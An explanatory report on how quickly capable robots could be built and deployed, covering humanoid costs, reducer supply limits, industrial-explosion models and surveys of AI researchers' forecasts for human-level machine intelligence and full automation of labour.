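Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, is more concerned about the quantity of training data. In *Good Old-Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000-Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025), he estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model, and robots have no comparable supply of data. Goldberg thought that simulation works well for acrobatics but poorly for handling objects, and that video does not show exactly how a robot should move. He proposed using conventional engineering to make robots good enough to sell, so that they can collect data while they work, as self-driving taxis and parcel-sorting robots already do.

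Companies have begun to close the gap in hours of data. According to Леви, Index was growing by about 35 minutes of video every second in September 2026, or about 2,100 years a year. At that rate Index would need almost 50 years to reach 100,000 years of video, and less if the rate keeps rising. Maniformer's million hours come to 114 years. These figures give only a sense of scale, because an hour of video does not equal an hour of reading. Goldberg's objection about what video leaves out would still apply to a collection of any size.

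Figure's comparison is the best evidence so far against both objections. Training on human video made its robots about six times as likely to finish a chore, although the video contained no touch data and no robot movements. But folding a towel to within an inch doesn't take much precision. Brooks's argument concerns finer work, such as handling a match, and nobody has published a comparable test of that. A large, independent test of such tasks, with and without touch data, would settle much of the dispute.

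In November 2026, ChinaTalk reported from the Conference on Robot Learning in Austin, the field's leading academic meeting, that "the robots still suck". Its reporters saw real progress since the previous year in test scores, hardware and reinforcement learning, but thought only an expert would notice it. The people they met disagreed about what would work. Many companies were relying on collecting ever more data from people, while an entrepreneur who favoured simulation predicted that none of the data collectors would exist within a year. Speakers and students joked darkly that OpenAI's Astra would put them out of work, and the mood grew gloomier when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, with its RoboDojo score, on the first day of the conference.

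Good software alone would not be enough to put robots to work. A year earlier, a roboticist had told the same reporters that even someone who built a perfect general-purpose robot brain would be only about 20% of the way to having any effect on the world.

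## How quickly capable robots could be built and put to work

Finally, the forecast assumes that manufacturers will build enough robots to matter. Factories already use about five million industrial robots, but most of these repeat programmed movements. Humanoids are far rarer. Analysts expect manufacturers to ship 50,000 to 60,000 of them in 2026, most of which will probably work in shows, research or reception areas. If a humanoid that could replace manual workers appeared soon, output could reach several million a year by the end of 2030. Reaching a billion would probably take much longer, unless robots did most of the work of making more robots.

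### From one successful task to years of work

To replace a worker, a robot that can fold a towel has to do so hundreds of times a day for years. That is much harder than doing it once, according to an Economist article in the Hindustan Times, and harder still in a dusty factory or a greasy kitchen. One reason is that the wires running through a robot's joints bend with every movement and eventually break. Reflex, a Brooklyn company that makes humanoids on wheels, wants its wires to survive at least 20 million bends. If a joint moved once every three seconds, such wires would last about 16,700 hours, which is eight years of single shifts or less than two years of continuous work.

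The more parts a robot has, the more often it breaks down. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, count 20 to 40 reducers in a typical humanoid. A reducer is a set of gears that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. If a robot has 30 reducers and each lasts 30,000 hours on average, one will fail about every 1,000 hours. A million such robots, working 6,000 hours a year each, would need six million repairs a year for their reducers alone.

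Robots also have to be safe near people. Factories usually put a fence around an industrial arm and fit an emergency stop that cuts its power. But a two-legged robot falls over when it loses power. A 60-kilogram robot with its centre of gravity a metre up lands with as much energy as a 10-kilogram weight dropped from six metres. Brooks considers the safety of people near walking humanoids an unsolved problem. Agility Robotics, the American maker of a warehouse humanoid called Digit, has a partial answer. The newest Digit puts down its load and squats when it meets a safety situation it cannot interpret (Black, 2026, *These humanoid robots will bring clarity to all the hype*).

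Finally, the robot has to cost less than a worker for the same amount of work:

cost of one worker-hour = yearly cost ÷ (hours worked per year × speed relative to a person)

Agility's filings with US regulators provide real prices for this calculation. The Robot Report puts the rent for a Digit at about $8,500 a month, including software and maintenance. Dynamo, a venture capital firm, adds a deployment fee of about $25,000 and calculates a total of $535,000 over the five years that Agility assumes the robot will last, or $107,000 a year. The table shows this cost divided by the amount of work the robot might do.

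| Hours worked per year | As fast as a person | Half as fast | A quarter as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (one shift) | $54 | $107 | $214 |
| 4,000 (two shifts) | $27 | $54 | $107 |
| 6,000 (three shifts) | $18 | $36 | $71 |

The robot saves money over a worker who costs $30 an hour only if it matches a person's speed for at least two shifts a day. Most of the robots in the previous section were slower than a person. The table leaves out the time people spend supervising robots and correcting their mistakes. Electricity adds little to the cost, since Infobae's *Robots humanoides* (2026) estimates that a humanoid working one shift a day uses $30 to $90 worth a year.

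Customers pay $100,000 a year for a robot, while the materials for the previous model cost $125,000. Black calls this a mismatch, but a robot that works for three years brings in $300,000, so the business depends on how long the robots last. The Digits at Agility's nine customer sites have worked a total of 65,000 hours. One robot working three shifts a day for five years would work 30,000 hours, so the whole fleet has worked only slightly more than two robots would in that time.

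Homes are an easier market in some ways. 1X, another maker of humanoids, advertises its NEO home robot for $20,000, or $499 a month, according to Market Business News. If NEO did chores that would take a person an hour each day, the subscription would cost about $16 per hour saved. Slowness matters less in an empty house, where the robot can take all afternoon to do the laundry. However, 1X expects NEO to need help from remote human operators with harder chores, and paying them adds to the cost. Experts expect the first million humanoids in American homes in 5 to 15 years, according to Infobae's *Los robots tendrán un impacto económico asombroso* (2026).

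### How many robots there are

The number of industrial robots in use rose by 9% in 2025 to a record five million, according to the International Federation of Robotics (2026), and factories installed more than 600,000 new ones that year. These are mostly arms that weld, lift or assemble.

Manufacturers shipped about 19,100 humanoids in the first half of 2026, up from 5,100 a year earlier, according to Smart Analytics Global, a research firm cited in WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). The firm expects about 60,000 for the whole year and half a million a year by 2030. A rival firm, Counterpoint, counted over 22,000 in the same six months but expects only a little over 50,000 for the year, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026). The counts are uncertain partly because companies disagree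 about what qualifies as a humanoid. Agibot, the market leader, also sells robots with a human-like upper body on wheels, which its competitor Unitree objects to calling humanoids.

The forecast of 60,000 humanoids may be slightly high. *What is a humanoid robot?* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026) cites Smart Analytics' count of 16,500 in the third quarter. To reach 60,000, manufacturers would have to ship about 24,400 in the fourth quarter, almost 50% more than in the third.

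The two firms seem to disagree about what the robots do. Smart Analytics puts industrial and commercial uses at more than 70% of shipments. El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) gives Counterpoint's breakdown for the first half of the year:

| Use | Share of humanoids shipped |
|---|---|
| Entertainment and performance | 33.6% |
| Research and collecting training data | 27% |
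| Guiding visitors in public places | 19% |
| Manufacturing | 12.8% |
| Logistics | 4.9% |

The two counts may differ only because of how "commercial" is defined. Everything in the table except research and data collection adds up to 70.3%, so the counts would agree if Smart Analytics treats robots that dance at trade fairs as commercial. By Counterpoint's figures, about 3,900 humanoids went to manufacturing and logistics in six months, while factories install around 300,000 ordinary industrial robots in the same time. In December, Counterpoint still described factory and warehouse projects as proofs of concept and expected clearer growth there in the first half of 2027, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026).

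The average price of a Unitree humanoid fell 72% in two years, from 593,400 yuan (about $82,600) in 2023 to 166,400 yuan (about $23,000) in 2025. Some of that drop may come from selling smaller robots, since Unitree's child-sized G1 costs about $13,500. But full-sized machines have become cheaper too. A humanoid that cost a New York University laboratory around $1 million in the mid-2000s now has a Chinese equivalent at about $50,000, according to the Hindustan Times article. Better batteries from electric cars and better motors from drones have helped lower prices, though more dexterous hands still add to them.

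### Ten months at a BMW factory

In a pilot at BMW's factory in Spartanburg, South Carolina, Figure's earlier humanoid, Figure 02, worked in regular production for ten months in 2025, picking up sheet-metal parts and positioning them for welding. BMW says the robot moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours and helped to produce more than 30,000 cars. That is roughly three parts per car and one part every 50 seconds.

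The robot worked about 29 hours a week on average, less than a full-time employee. BMW also installed extra safety barriers and partitions and improved the factory's 5G coverage. The pilot is good evidence that a humanoid can repeat a narrow job tens of thousands of times. It provides much less evidence about safety near people, since the barriers kept people away from the robot, or about how quickly the robot could have learned a different job.

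### How long it would take to reach a billion

A billion robots would be about one for every eight people. The time needed to reach that number depends on the growth rate:

years = log(target ÷ present number) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

At 9% growth a year, the number of industrial robots would take about 61 years to rise 200-fold, from five million to one billion. The table compares this with three growth rates for humanoids, starting from 60,000 a year in 2026. Smart Analytics' forecast of half a million a year by 2030 implies the 70% rate.

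| | Growth per year | Time to double | Time to reach a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots in use | 9% | 8 years | 61 years |
| Humanoids shipped per year | 70% | 16 months | 18 years |
| Humanoids shipped per year | 100% | 12 months | 14 years |
| Humanoids shipped per year | 200% (tripling) | 8 months | 9 years |

Tripling gives a date in the mid-2030s and 9% growth gives one in the 2080s, but neither rate is a forecast. Tripling is easy to sustain when output is tiny, and Denain and Rivière consider the recent trend in humanoids anomalous because most buyers want them for research or marketing. The 9% rate comes from machines that mostly can't do the jobs in question, so sales of a much more capable robot would probably grow faster.

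Robots also wear out and have to be replaced. If humanoids last five years, keeping a billion at work takes 200 million new ones a year, about twice the world's current annual production of motor vehicles.

### What would stop output from tripling

Denain and Rivière found that reducers would be the first part to run out. Cameras, batteries and bearings are plentiful, and the world's servo motors, which move a joint to an exact position, would be enough for about 4.5 million humanoids a year. The world's reducers would be enough for only about 500,000, even if every other industry stopped buying them. If humanoid output tripled every year from 60,000, it would pass that limit in 2028. Robots with very dexterous hands could reach the limit sooner, because each hand may need dozens of small motors and gears.

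Manufacturers can make more reducers, which need far less precision than computer chips. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and more than two years in most Western countries, although converting a car plant can take as little as six months. Denain and Rivière think that if robots became able to do most manual tasks and demand surged at the end of 2027, manufacturers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. If output tripled every year, it would reach 4.9 million in 2030, so that growth rate could continue until then, but only if a highly capable robot arrived soon and suppliers expanded aggressively.

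The following years would be harder. Building a billion humanoids a year would take about 2,000 times today's output of planetary reducers, the type that carries the load in joints such as the thigh. Denain and Rivière estimate that 20 factories the size of Tesla's plant in Texas could build 10 million humanoids a year, so assembling a billion would take about 2,000 such factories.

Factory output can sometimes more than double each year in wartime. American production of fighter planes grew 2.8-fold a year during the Second World War, and tank production grew 4.5-fold. But wartime governments could order car factories to switch to weapons, and the growth lasted only a few years. The synthetic rubber industry took four years to build from almost nothing, even with huge government spending.

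Politics could also delay production. Powerful electric motors often use magnets made from rare earths, a group of metals whose supply China dominates. Jacobs reports in *The US just banned Chinese humanoid robots and power inverters* that US officials have cited this dominance as an example of how a country can use control of key materials as leverage. A manufacturer outside China could therefore run short of motors even if the world was making enough.

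On 28 July 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission barred new models of foreign-made humanoids and other mobile robots from receiving the approval they need to be sold in the country. According to National Law Review's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List*, one reason was that somebody had remotely accessed thousands of foreign-made robots in American homes. The rule exempts fixed industrial arms and does not immediately affect models that already have approval.

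The FCC rule also limits foreign parts. Mondaq's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices To The Covered List* explains that a robot counts as domestic only if it is made in the United States and American components make up more than 65% of the cost of its parts, a threshold that rises to 75% in 2029. Chinese companies made more than 97% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, so the rule cuts American buyers off from most new models unless officials grant waivers. It does much less to slow production in China. Agility has a factory in Oregon that could eventually make 10,000 robots a year, but its largest order is for 1,000. GeekWire found in the company's filings that this order comes from one unnamed customer and depends on Agility meeting certain milestones.

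### Robots that build robots

All these limits are for factories run by people. If robots could do that work, each new robot would help build the next ones, and output could grow much faster. The research organisation Forethought, which published work on this idea in 2025, calls it an industrial explosion.

Suppose that making one robot takes 6,000 hours of robot labour, including its share of the mining, the factories and the power stations. A robot that works 6,000 hours a year could then make one robot a year. If none wore out, the number of robots would double every year. If one in five wore out each year, the number would grow by 80% a year and double in about 14 months. If every robot wore out after a year, the new robots would only replace the old ones. Durability therefore affects the speed of an industrial explosion as well as the cost of labour.

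Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimated how quickly an automated economy could double its output. He took US government tables of what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017 and replaced human workers with robots and computer chips. He then used a method of von Neumann's to find the fastest rate at which such an economy could grow by reinvesting everything it made. In this model, output doubled roughly every year, or in well under two years once he allowed for construction time. Today's economy grows much more slowly because it consumes about four-fifths of what it produces. Building many more factories now would be pointless, since there would be nobody to work in them.

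The start would be slower because today's economy has few machines that can make robots. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double the first time and two years the second. Robot production grows from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill divide the process into three phases. AI first directs human workers, then machines reproduce without human help, and finally factories build products atom by atom. They discuss doubling times as short as a week. The last phase requires a kind of manufacturing that nobody has built, whereas Binder's estimate requires no new production technology beyond AI and robots.

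Binder assumes an AI that can do all human cognitive work and argues that it could also control robots. People have handled radioactive material through remote-controlled arms since the 1940s, and surgeons operate through robotic instruments. He concludes that the machinery is already good enough and that only the control is missing. He calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing a worker who costs $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks if it worked at human speed around the clock. At a quarter of that speed for 12 hours a day, it would take almost a year.

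Alex Gajewski, a co-founder of the Californian robotics laboratory Pantograph, expects that in less than two years a robot will be able to assemble others like itself, according to the Hindustan Times article. He argues that AI can already plan complex tasks, so robots lack only reliable individual movements. In recent tests, however, language models struggled to combine short tasks into whole jobs. Assembly is also only the last stage of production. A robot that assembles another from bought parts still depends on the factories that make reducers, motors and chips. Faster assembly would not shorten the wait for those parts, which limits the overall speedup (Amdahl's law).

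### Why the spread could be slower

The most direct objection to an industrial explosion is that supply chains can hold it back, because a single missing part can stop a production line. Binder replies that a few tasks that only people can do would not limit growth for long. If robots did 19 tasks out of 20, the workers they replaced could move to the remaining one, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This holds if those workers can do the remaining task. A warehouse worker could probably learn to inspect parcels within a week, but would need far longer to learn to repair the machines that print computer chips.

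Past technologies also give reason to expect delay. Industrial robots have been on sale since the 1960s, yet annual installations took about a decade to double, reaching 542,000 in 2024. Adoption has also been uneven. South Korea has 1,066 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers, while the world average is 152. Matching South Korea's rate worldwide would take about seven times as many robots but no new inventions. Low wages explain some of the gap, since a robot saves less money where labour is cheap.

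Binder thinks capable robots would spread more like skilled workers than like earlier machines. Industrial arms spread slowly, partly because engineers had to program every movement at great expense, and a robot that follows spoken instructions would avoid much of that cost. He also points out that people took up generative AI faster than personal computers or the internet. But generative AI is software, which a company can try without buying a machine or installing safety barriers. Agibot, which had built 20,000 robots by September 2026, told the Global Times that making a prototype, mass-producing it and maintaining it for years are separate challenges (*Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026).

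A few years of delay would matter little to Binder's conclusion, since he thinks nobody knows whether sufficiently capable AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He also doubts that regulation could stop the growth, because any country that banned robots would fall behind those that allowed them. *Humanoid robots*, by the consultancy McKinsey, puts full-scale use of humanoids years away, because manufacturers still have to make them safe to use without fences, keep them running for long periods, improve their dexterity and mobility, and cut their cost radically.

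## When researchers and forecasters expect it

Researchers and forecasters give dates from 2028 to 2098 for machines that match or surpass people, and they define success in different ways. In a December 2024 survey, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every human task better and more cheaply by 2042. For every human occupation, they gave a 50% chance only by 2098, even though occupations consist of tasks.

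### Two questions about nearly the same event

The longest series of predicted dates comes from AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey, the largest of the four, and gives the wording of its two main questions.

One question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The other is about full automation of labour (FAOL), which is reached "when all occupations are fully automatable". An occupation is fully automatable "when unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". For both questions, respondents had to ignore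 any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as being acceptable on a jury. They also had to "think feasibility, not adoption", so a job counts once machines could do it, even if no employer uses them.

Neither definition mentions robots, but both include physical work. "Every task" covers folding a shirt as well as proving a theorem, and "all occupations" covers roofers and plumbers. The FAOL question comes slightly closer to mentioning robots, with the phrase "machines could be built to carry out the task". Because the HLMI question has "intelligence" in its name, a hurried reader might think only of mental work.

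Both definitions are stricter than the forecast, which requires machines to surpass people in nearly all abilities. A single task that is hard to automate would delay HLMI. Their cost condition makes the definitions stricter still. A Digit warehouse robot working a single shift would fail that condition against a $30-an-hour worker, even if it worked at human speed.

### How thousands of answers become one date

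Each respondent supplies three points on a curve. Half of them say how many years it will take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half give the chance that it will arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years. (For FAOL, the last period is 50 years.)

A computer then fits a curve to each person's three points, which gives a probability for any year. Grace and colleagues used the gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at zero today and climb towards 100%. Only two numbers control the curve's shape, so it often misses one of the three points. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes a respondent who expected a 90% chance within 150 years, where the fitted curve gave 99.98%. More flexible curves fixed such errors but hardly changed the overall result.

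The last step is to average everyone's probabilities for each year:

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)] ÷ N

Here F₁(t) is the first person's probability that the milestone will arrive by year t, and N is the number of people. The published date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%.

This is very different from averaging the dates people gave. Some respondents answered "never", which Grace and colleagues entered as 100 million years, so the mean answer for when FAOL would reach a 50% chance was 784,000 years. Averaging probabilities avoids this problem because someone who thinks it will never happen contributes a probability of zero for every year.

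The method has a weakness when opinion is divided, because a few people changing their minds can move the result by more than a century. Suppose four people out of ten are certain machines will reach the milestone within 20 years, and the other six are certain it will take 200. The average probability stays at 40% from year 20 until year 200, when it passes 50%. If two of the six switch to the earlier date, it passes 50% within 20 years.

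The FAOL answers look like a milder version of this example. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of probabilities near zero and another near 100%. The average curve reached 20% by 2051 but did not reach 80% until 2843. That late date mostly reflects people who gave low probabilities for every date, rather than a considered forecast for that century. The curve is nearly flat for a long time, so a small change in opinion can move the 50% date by decades. The HLMI answers were less divided, and their average curve went from 20% in 2031 to 80% in 2110.

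### The dates since 2016

AI Impacts published the 2024 survey in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The table compares its forecast dates, as reported by the Hungarian news site Portfolio, with those from the earlier surveys.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
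| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

For the 2024 survey, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at any of five leading conferences or in one journal. It received 2,052 responses and kept 1,580 after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

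HLMI was 45 years away by these estimates in 2016 and 18 years away in 2024. The largest drop came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT launched. AI Impacts also widened its sample in 2023, from two conferences to all six venues. Researchers from the original two gave much the same answers as the rest, so the drop was a real change of opinion.

The 2022 and 2023 surveys both asked about the same 32 tasks, such as folding laundry and transcribing speech. The expected dates for these tasks moved only one year earlier on average, while the dates for high-level machine intelligence and full automation of labor moved 12 and 48 years earlier. Most of the tasks were already expected within ten years, so their dates had less room to move. Even so, the difference suggests that many researchers changed their general impression of AI more than their view of what it would be able to do next.

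Another question led to a similar date. In the 2025 journal version of the same paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that respondents estimated how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they started working in it. Projecting that progress forward at a constant rate gave a median of 19 years from 2023, or 2042. But 60% of respondents thought progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field, and 17% thought it had been slower.

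HLMI requires machines to be better than people, but not vastly better. In 2023, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within 30 years. Respondents were about evenly divided on whether the argument for an intelligence explosion, which Good first made, is broadly correct.

### Why the two questions give such different answers

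A machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every job, because a job is a collection of tasks. The chance of FAOL by any given year should therefore be at least as high as the chance of HLMI. In all four surveys, researchers' answers implied that it was lower.

In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked whether researchers really expect people to build AI that does everything better than humans and then "effectively sit on that for several generations". If respondents thought about adoption rather than feasibility, despite the instructions, that could explain part of the gap. Industrial robots have spread slowly, so a researcher might well expect employers to take decades to automate every job.

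Grace and colleagues suggest another explanation, that people think of physical work when they consider occupations but not when they consider tasks. If so, the HLMI date would be mainly a forecast about thinking, and the extra 56 years would be the time robotics needs to catch up. This would fit the evidence that robots are still slow and clumsy with everyday objects.

But the FAOL respondents' other answers count against physical work being the main reason for the late date. Each also named an existing job that they thought would be among the last that machines could take over. The most common categories were computing and mathematics (91 answers), science (77), healthcare (56), management (49), and arts and media (39). If physical work were the main obstacle, electricians and builders should have come near the top, but no category of manual trades was in the top five. This evidence is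 not decisive, since researchers may have favoured jobs like their own, and healthcare includes people who do physical work, such as surgeons and nurses.

The order of the questions may matter more. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then thought of a job that would take especially long to automate. They did not have to think of the hardest task before giving a date for HLMI. This makes a difference because people easily underestimate how hard it is to meet a condition that covers every task or occupation. If each of 20 occupations has a 95% chance of being automatable by some date, and the chances are independent, the chance that all 20 will be automatable by then is only 36%.

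If this explanation is right, the FAOL respondents took the word "every" more seriously, and their later date deserves more attention than it usually gets. Adamczewski found that the HLMI date has been reported far more widely. Researchers could test the explanation by asking a random half of the HLMI respondents to name the hardest task before giving a date.

Adamczewski's own solution was to combine the 2023 answers to the two questions and use the median probability for each year instead of the mean. This gave a 20% chance by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. He was only moderately confident that combining the questions was an improvement, and had very low confidence that the median was better than the mean.

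### Asking for a year or a probability

A second framing effect is that answers to each question differed between people who named a number of years and people who named a probability. The table gives each group's median answers in 2023.

| | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
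| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

People who named a year gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years, while people who named a probability gave it a 30% chance within 20 years and 50% within 40. After fitting curves to the answers and averaging them, Grace and colleagues put the 50% point at 17 years (2040) for the first group and 34 years (2057) for the second. They do not know which group's answers are more accurate, so they weight the two equally.

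Individual researchers also disagree widely. Of those who named a year for a 50% chance of HLMI, about one in seven put it seven years away or less, and about one in seven put it 50 years away or more. For FAOL, the corresponding cutoffs were 20 and 200 years. The large number of respondents makes the average more precise but doesn't mean they agree.

### What researchers expected of robots

The surveys also covered specific skills, some of which need a body. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could get a machine to do it with less than a year of work. The table compares the 2023 answers with what robots had done by late 2026.

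| Task | 50% chance by | Robots in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km of city streets, on two legs | 2033 or earlier | Faster than any person over 100 metres |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothes-shop employee | 2033 or earlier | 95% success with T-shirts and shorts, at about a fifth of human speed |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new home | 2040 | Still struggle with much simpler household tasks |

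The running forecast looks likely to come true early. The fastest men run 5 kilometres in just under 13 minutes, or about 6.5 metres a second. Tiangong Ultra averaged 11.6 metres a second in its 100-metre race, so to match them it would have to keep up only 56% of that speed for 5 kilometres. It would also need a battery and joints that could withstand the run, and it would have to get round corners without falling.

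The forecast for folding laundry is less certain, because the best robots would have to work about five times faster. Better control software has made some robots several times faster without a new model, so seven years could be enough.

Wiring a house involves most of what is difficult for robots. An electrician has to pull flexible cable through holes in walls, feel when it catches, and fix small parts in places that are hard to see. Every house is different, and a mistake can start a fire. Yet in 2023 researchers expected machines to be able to do it in 17 years, sooner than the 22 years they expected AI to need to prove theorems that the top mathematics journals would publish, although Moravec's paradox would suggest the reverse order.

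The surveys show some movement towards Moravec's view. Between 2016 and 2023, researchers moved their dates for truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople later. They moved their date earlier only for AI researchers, the one occupation of the four surveyed that involves almost no physical work. Grace and colleagues also compared the 2016 dates for 18 tasks with those in the later surveys and found that 15 had moved later. Researchers had evidently been too optimistic about many skills in 2016, even while they put HLMI as far away as 2061.

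### Other polls and panels

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports an earlier poll, run in 2012 and 2013, in which the median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance by 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. The poll used the same term as the AI Impacts surveys but defined it much more weakly, as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Some professions could therefore stay out of reach. Most of the 170 respondents had attended a conference on the philosophy of AI or on general-purpose AI, and such people may be more inclined than other researchers to think such a machine achievable.

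In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, surveyed a panel that included AI experts and "superforecasters", people who have done unusually well at predicting events in past tournaments. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Here AGI means a system that is better than 90% of the professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, so the dates don't cover most of the forecast's claims about robotics.

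These estimates are also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Half of 80% is 40%, so the experts' answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. Without that condition, their 50% date would be some years later. The calculation is approximate because it combines the median answers to two questions.

The panel's AGI question also uses an unusual test, whether most panel members agree that AGI exists. An earlier question to the same panel shows how easily people can misread such forecasts. Experts predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had progressed rapidly, and their average answer was 23%. The institute at first reported this as the probability of rapid progress. But the average would also be 23% if every expert were certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", and then none of them would expect most of the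 panel to choose it. A comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, records that the institute changed the wording after critics pointed out the error.

Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, has a question on when the first general AI system will arrive. To qualify, the system must use a robot to assemble a detailed model car from instructions, pass a long conversation test, and do well on exam questions and programming problems. In July 2026, the forecast from about 1,900 people was October 2032. The forecast on a separate question about "weakly general" AI, which has no robot test, was August 2028.

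| Forecast | What machines must do | Physical work | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI (2026) | pass a set of tests | none | 2028 |
| Metaculus, general AI (2026) | pass a harder set of tests | assemble a model car | 2032 |
| Portfolio, HLMI (2024) | every task, better and more cheaply | included | 2042 |
| Müller and Bostrom (2012–13) | most professions, as well as a typical person | included | 2040–2050 |
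| Forecasting Research Institute, experts (2026) | every mainly non-physical occupation, better than 90% of professionals | none | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Portfolio, FAOL (2024) | every occupation, better and more cheaply | included | 2098 |

Forecasts that require physical work do not always have later dates. The Metaculus question includes a robot, but its date is 18 years earlier than the one from the institute's experts, who could ignore robots. Part of the reason is that building one model car is far easier than outperforming almost every professional at hundreds of jobs. Metaculus forecasters also choose to take part, and people who expect AI to advance quickly may be more likely to do so.

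A poll by the news site Cybernews in October 2026 gave the earliest dates for AGI. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22% of the 103 researchers polled thought AGI already existed, and another 44% expected it within five years. Only 4% thought it was impossible, though 52% thought it needed a fundamental breakthrough. AGI here meant a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. The definition did not mention cost or physical work. The percentages are rough because there were so few respondents.

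### Who answers the surveys

Nine out of ten people invited to take the 2024 AI Impacts survey did not respond, and the results would be misleading if those who did had unusual opinions. In 2023, when 15% responded, AI Impacts kept its invitations vague to avoid mainly attracting people with strong views about AI, and offered each participant $50. Grace and colleagues looked for signs that particular groups were more likely to respond and found nothing that would change the results much, but they could not check the opinions of people who never replied.

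The invitation list may be a bigger problem. Leading AI companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its names, so the 2024 survey probably included too few of their researchers, who seem to expect faster progress. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical that AI would start to improve itself explosively.

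Company researchers see new models before anyone else, which is a reason to take them seriously, but they also have money and careers invested in rapid progress. Academics have a different reason for bias. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) says the field became wary of predictions after the "AI winters", when researchers had a bad reputation for promising too much. It also describes how hard it has become to find a concrete task that AI researchers are sure AI will not manage soon. That is hard to reconcile with the survey's forecast of a 50% chance of automating every job by 2098, unless its respondents have changed their minds since 2024 or were thinking of different obstacles.

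In 2023, researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others did. A survey with a different mix of countries could therefore give a noticeably different date, even if nobody changed their opinion.

### Whether the forecasts have been too slow

AI researchers know the technology, but they have no special training in prediction. The superforecasters have a record of accuracy on other subjects, and they expect AGI slightly earlier than the experts do. Inexperience at forecasting therefore probably does not explain the experts' early dates.

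The panel's shorter-term forecasts may err in the other direction. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for the longest tasks the model can complete at a given success rate. On 20 April 2026, the longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which would mean doubling about every seven months. At that rate, models would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027, but the experts' median date for that was 2030. They seem to have expected progress to slow sharply after 2026. The superforecasters expected 3.5 hours by the end of the year and eight hours in 2028, which is closer to a steady rate.

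A slowdown is possible, but the institute's researchers have written that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. According to Portfolio, the median expert also expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies.

The AI Impacts dates give a similar impression. The HLMI date has moved earlier three times in a row, by 19 years in total. If researchers had taken all the available evidence into account, each new survey would have been as likely to move the date later as earlier. Three moves are not many, and the first was only two years, but the pattern suggests that researchers had been slow to adjust. The 2042 forecast may already be outdated, because the answers behind it were more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them.

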